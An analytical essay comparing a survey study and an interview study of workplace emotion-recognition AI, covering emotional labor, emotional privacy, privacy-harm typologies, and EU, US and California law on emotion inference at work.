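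Worker control is a bigger challenge to the survey study's argument, because the technology would then amplify workers' intentions instead of employers'. P57 hoped to catch an OCD relapse early, and an app that reported only to P57 could do that without telling the employer anything. But then the employer has little obvious reason to be involved. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study suggested that employers could give people $500 for health technology and not ask how they used it. So the argument against emotion AI is fairly strong when employers receive inferences about individuals, but much weaker when workers choose the tool and keep the results.

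### Where the law draws the line

European Union law comes close to the study's conclusion. The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but the ban has applied only since 2 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). (Andalibi's Interactions article gives the earlier date for the ban.) The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power at work as well as doubts about the technology's reliability, so better accuracy would address only some of the lawmakers' concerns.

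HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes that the ban extends to recruitment and probation. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that it covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. Software that analyzes only the wording of messages therefore seems to fall outside the ban. Tech Brew mentions a product of this general kind, a Slack integration that monitors employees' chats for "sentiment and toxicity".

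Several of the survey's vignettes, such as diagnosing mental illness early, describe uses that resemble those covered by the medical and safety exceptions. However, the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the exceptions narrowly. Under them, employers may not carry out general stress monitoring, and systems for detecting burnout or depression at work remain illegal. Many of the uses in the vignettes about faces would therefore probably be banned. Predicting whether an employee might harm others, the purpose respondents minded least, is more likely to qualify for the safety exception.

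No US federal law does the same, and Tech Brew reports that employers in most states don't have to tell workers about electronic monitoring. State privacy laws on biometric data add some protection, but in 2024 Biometric Update's *Emotion AI excites some businesses, but the legal landscape feels fickle* described the rules as inconsistent across the country. Requiring disclosure also does little for workers who can't afford to quit.

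In the Interactions article, Andalibi argues that the US should follow the EU and go further by covering other high-stakes settings, such as healthcare. Under this proposal, US law would treat data about emotions, including emotions that software infers, as sensitive and would make emotional privacy a civil right. Andalibi also wants the patent office to ask applicants for evidence of how they tested their systems, and to require audits before anyone deploys them. The patent office is an odd choice for this, because a company doesn't need a patent to sell a product.

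The article cites the survey in support and says workers "report" that emotional surveillance causes anxiety and distraction, but the survey's respondents were mostly predicting these effects. To learn whether they happen, researchers have to ask people whose employers already monitor them.

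## How the interview study on surveillance and emotional labor differs

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in the US. Six said their employers already used software to infer their emotions, and nine imagined what that would be like. The paper labels the first group "Pc", for cognizant of emotion AI at work, and the second "Pn". The interviews took place over Zoom between June and October 2021 and lasted about 90 minutes each.

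The interviewers asked the second group to start from monitoring they already knew. Someone whose workplace had video cameras, for example, imagined that the cameras could also detect feelings. The researchers took more care than the survey's designers to avoid steering people. They recruited workers who knew of employer monitoring in general, to avoid attracting only people with strong views on emotion AI. They did not say "AI", "surveillance" or "mental health" unless the interviewee used the term first, and they asked about privacy last.

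The six with experience were three customer service representatives, a schoolteacher, a healthcare aide and a research and development associate. They qualified by reporting in a screening questionnaire that a tool at work automatically inferred their internal states. The paper describes no check with employers or vendors, so some of the six may have misunderstood what the software did. The findings quote only four of them, leaving out one customer service representative and the research and development associate, the only one whose job was clearly not public-facing.

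### Enforcing emotional labor and hiding behind it

The paper's central idea has two steps, both about emotional labor, which means managing one's feelings to suit a job. The first step is that monitoring enforces emotional labor. Employers have long told service staff to be pleasant, but a supervisor can't listen to every call. Pc6, a customer service representative, said that software monitored her calls. If it inferred that she was "not perky enough", she got a "whisper" that said, "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" Workers couldn't see what the software inferred or how their employer used it, so it was safest to seem cheerful all the time.

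Emotional labor also protects workers, because someone who smiles on demand keeps their real feelings to themselves. Pc1, the teacher, said her employer analyzed her face and voice during remote lessons to help measure her performance. She sometimes disagreed with an automated lesson plan and did not want her employer to know, so she controlled her face and lowered her voice. Pn14, an immigration officer, feared that emotion AI would expose officers who disliked changes at work but didn't feel safe saying so.

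Roemmich and colleagues conclude that employers can use the software to demand a display of emotion and to detect the feelings behind it. Pc6's account supports the first part well. The second is less certain, because a program that analyzes faces and voices has access only to what a worker shows. Pc1 did not report that the software detected what she really felt, so her efforts may have worked. The clearer change is that she could never relax them, since any slip during a lesson might count. Software could find the feelings behind a convincing smile only if it were much better than the research on faces suggests it is.

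### Emotional privacy

The paper introduces the term "emotional privacy", meaning privacy over one's emotions. For the interviewees, the important boundary was between feelings they expressed and feelings they kept to themselves. Pn11, a social worker, did not mind staff surveys about how she felt, because she could choose what to answer, but she objected to software inferring her feelings from her writing or her body's reactions. Interviewees also objected when they had nothing to hide. Pn8, a teacher, said the software might show that she was really happy, and she didn't think anyone needed to know that either.

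Roemmich and colleagues argue that individuals should have a right to keep their emotional information private and to be free from emotional manipulation. They suggest that this could be a civil right, like those that legal scholars Danielle Citron and Neil Richards have proposed for people's intimate and intellectual lives.

Freedom from manipulation is harder to define. Pc1 said her employer used emotion data to coach teachers on how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned that they might not get rehired. That looks manipulative, but a principal could do the same after sitting in on a lesson. Ordinary customer service training is also meant to benefit the employer by shaping what staff feel. The paper does not specify what would count as manipulation under the right, though it calls for more theoretical work on the concept.

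California has since adopted a narrower protection. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions. Before the signing, HR Dive described the bill as banning employers from using AI tools to surveil an employee's "individual emotional state", but still allowing surveillance for safety. The ban covers only employers, while the proposed right would also apply in places such as schools and hospitals. The word "individual" suggests that employers may still monitor a group's average mood.

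### The harms people described

Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, set out seven types of harm to help US courts, which often dismiss privacy cases because they don't recognize the injury. Roemmich and colleagues noticed during their analysis that the interviews fitted these types closely, and used them to sort what people said. The examples below separate what workers reported from what they imagined:

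| Type of harm | Reported by workers with experience | Imagined by workers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Pc3 had a constant sense of worry | Pn10 expected to be "a bit paranoid" |
| Autonomy | Pc3 and his coworkers felt obliged to consent | Pn12 expected workers to think more about the company's interests |
| Physical | Pc6 felt drained of energy | Pn8 thought her anger would raise her blood pressure |
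| Economic | Managers doubted Pc3's colleague after a review | Pn11 feared losing a promotion for not seeming happy |
| Reputational | None | Pn5 expected the software to misread her face as upset |
| Relationship | Pc7 and her coworkers asked why their employer didn't trust them | Pn12 expected to feel disregarded |
| Discrimination | Pc7's colleague felt forced to disclose a pregnancy | Pn13, a manager, thought the data could justify firing someone |

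Pc3 worked in a call center that analyzed webcam recordings to monitor employees' emotions. His employer asked staff to sign a consent form for "camera tracking". He called it "an all-in-or-nothing sort of situation", in which anyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign. One coworker did not sign willingly and had to leave. The others complained to each other only in person so that the company would have no digital record. Their boss sometimes overheard and stayed neutral.

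A colleague's performance review later combined the camera data with other sources and suggested that the colleague was unhappy in the job. Managers then began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role". Participants in Chowdhary and colleagues' study had worried that workers couldn't freely refuse a voluntary app, whereas Pc3's employer offered no choice.

Pc7 was a healthcare aide whose employer used video and audio to analyze how staff dealt with patients. One of her colleagues was pregnant and had not told the employer. The pregnancy affected the colleague's mood, and the employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and her "mistakes", meaning that she wasn't warm enough with patients. She felt forced to disclose her pregnancy, but the employer did not adjust its expectations and told her to improve or quit. According to Pc7, the colleague tried her best, but learning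 about the emotion monitoring put her under more pressure, and she eventually left.

This account is secondhand, and a patient's complaint could have led to the same outcome. But if Pc7 was right, the software gave the employer a way to treat an effect of pregnancy as poor performance.

Pn13, an audit manager, saw that possibility as an advantage. She recalled firing a woman "without cause" and thought emotion AI could supply "concrete data" to "build a case" in similar situations. She also said that women needed to keep their emotions out of the workplace. One manager's interview doesn't show how common this attitude is, but the survey includes no evidence from employers.

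**Three harms the typology may miss.** Roemmich and colleagues say that Citron and Solove's list doesn't fully capture three harms connected with emotional labor:

- **Heavier emotional labor.** Pn11 expected to have to manage her reactions for the software as well as for her clients. The authors think such constant effort can estrange people from their own feelings.
- **An unequal burden.** Pc6 and Pc7, both Black women, had to stay positive with racist customers or patients while software monitored their emotions. Both tried to see this as a chance to challenge prejudice, which the authors regard as extra work that racism creates.
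- **Chilled feeling.** Pc1 felt that she was not allowed even to feel angry at work. Her students might tell her she looked fat, and if she got "a little heated" in response, she expected an investigation.

Estrangement from one's feelings has the stronger claim to be missing from existing accounts of privacy harms, because it is different from ordinary distress. The heavier load on marginalized workers seems to be at least partly covered already by Citron and Solove, who call the unequal frequency and impact of privacy violations on marginalized people "a key aspect of discrimination harms". Two interviews show how Black women could carry a heavier load than other workers, but can't establish that this happens.

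Citron and Solove partly cover the third too. They list chilling effects as a harm to autonomy, but they define them as deterring people from civil liberties such as free speech and religious activity. Being deterred from feeling angry at a teenager doesn't fit that definition. It would also be difficult to bring before a court, since the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that a "subjective 'chill'" is no substitute for a specific objective harm. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) supports the more general complaint, noting that typologies of this kind come from US case and tort law and that people often experience privacy harms very differently.

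### The two papers side by side

| | Corvite and colleagues | Roemmich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Corvite, Roemmich, Rosenberg, Andalibi | Roemmich, Schaub, Andalibi |
| Method | Open-ended survey questions | Interviews of about 90 minutes |
| Sample | 395 US adults, employed or not | 15 US workers |
| Experience of emotion AI | Not established | Six reported it, nine imagined it |
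| Role of theory | Relational ethics, chosen beforehand | Several theories, matched to themes during analysis |
| Benefits | Asked about directly | Come up in passing |
| Emotional labor | One expected way of conforming | The central mechanism |
| Main conclusion | Doubtful that workplace use is defensible | A right to emotional privacy, and critical refusal |

The two studies differ less in theory than they seem to, since Roemmich and colleagues also cite Birhane for the view that workers, having less power, are best suited to identify the harms.

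In the survey, "refusal" mostly means a worker quitting or withholding consent, while in the interview study, "critical refusal" means organizations declining to adopt the technology. Roemmich and colleagues advise organizations to do this in their one-page summary. In the full paper, they also consider technical safeguards, such as adding statistical noise to group data so that nobody can identify an individual, but argue that many of the harms would remain.

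The survey is broader than the interview study, and it asked all participants about the technology's possible benefits. Many hoped emotion AI would get them support, a view that hardly appears in the interviews. The closest example there is Pn5, a manufacturing team lead who thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents.

The interviews add accounts of what happened after an employer introduced the software. A survey respondent predicted she would fake a smile, whereas Pc1 described controlling her face. Roemmich and colleagues also say the harms to autonomy occur no matter how precisely the software recognizes emotions. This is convincing for Pc3, who had to sign the form whether or not the cameras could read his emotions. It is also plausible for stress, because people worry about what they believe the software can do.

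But if belief is enough to cause stress, a camera that recorded nothing would cause the same stress as long as workers thought it was reading their emotions. The lack of a check on the software therefore matters less for this claim, since Pc3's worry was real even if he misunderstood the system. Without that check, the interviews also can't separate the effects of emotion AI from those of being watched.

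Both papers report that workers fear for their privacy and expect to have to perform emotions for the software. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the papers share two authors. One of them was first author of the interview study, did most of its coding, and was joint first author of the survey.

### What other research finds

*It's Always a Losing Game*, by Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University, provides a partial check on the 2023 study. The three researchers analyzed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance and interviewed ten workers, five of them in the US. Two of those five reported emotion AI.

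One had taught English online. Software notified her that it had detected smiles for only 17 minutes of a 30-minute lesson, and it marked her down for eye contact when she looked away to pick up a prop. Teachers who were flagged repeatedly could lose pay or their jobs. The other worked in customer support, where software flagged her as angry three times on one call. She said she never got angry at customers and the flags led to more surveillance. Both cases closely match Pc6's account of software enforcing a cheerful manner.

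Both women complained mainly that the software was wrong, a problem that the interview study illustrates only with imagined examples. The second step of Roemmich and colleagues' argument gets less support, because Sum and colleagues don't describe hiding one's feelings as a tactic. Workers more often tried to avoid the monitoring itself. The customer support worker sometimes said her camera was broken, and others used devices that jiggle a mouse to simulate activity. Some deliberately worked slowly or swapped advice with coworkers and strangers online. These tactics fall between the survey's two categories of conforming and refusing. Reddit users most often suggested quitting.

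Sum and colleagues used the word "surveillance" in their recruitment ad and drew many posts from the forum r/antiwork, so they probably heard from people who disliked monitoring more than most. They acknowledge this and say they were interested in resistance. They also found a reason why workers may not know what monitoring their employers use. The former English teacher had become an operations manager who tracked employees' company vehicles by GPS and didn't tell them because she thought knowing would make them anxious.

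Organizations may also have an option between adopting monitoring on their own terms and rejecting it. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) studied performance monitoring in US call centers using interviews, focus groups and quantitative data from 1,894 people. They found that unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by promoting monitoring that was fair and helped workers develop. Because they studied performance monitoring in general, their result may not apply to software that infers feelings, but it suggests that the strain of being monitored depends partly on how much say workers have in it.
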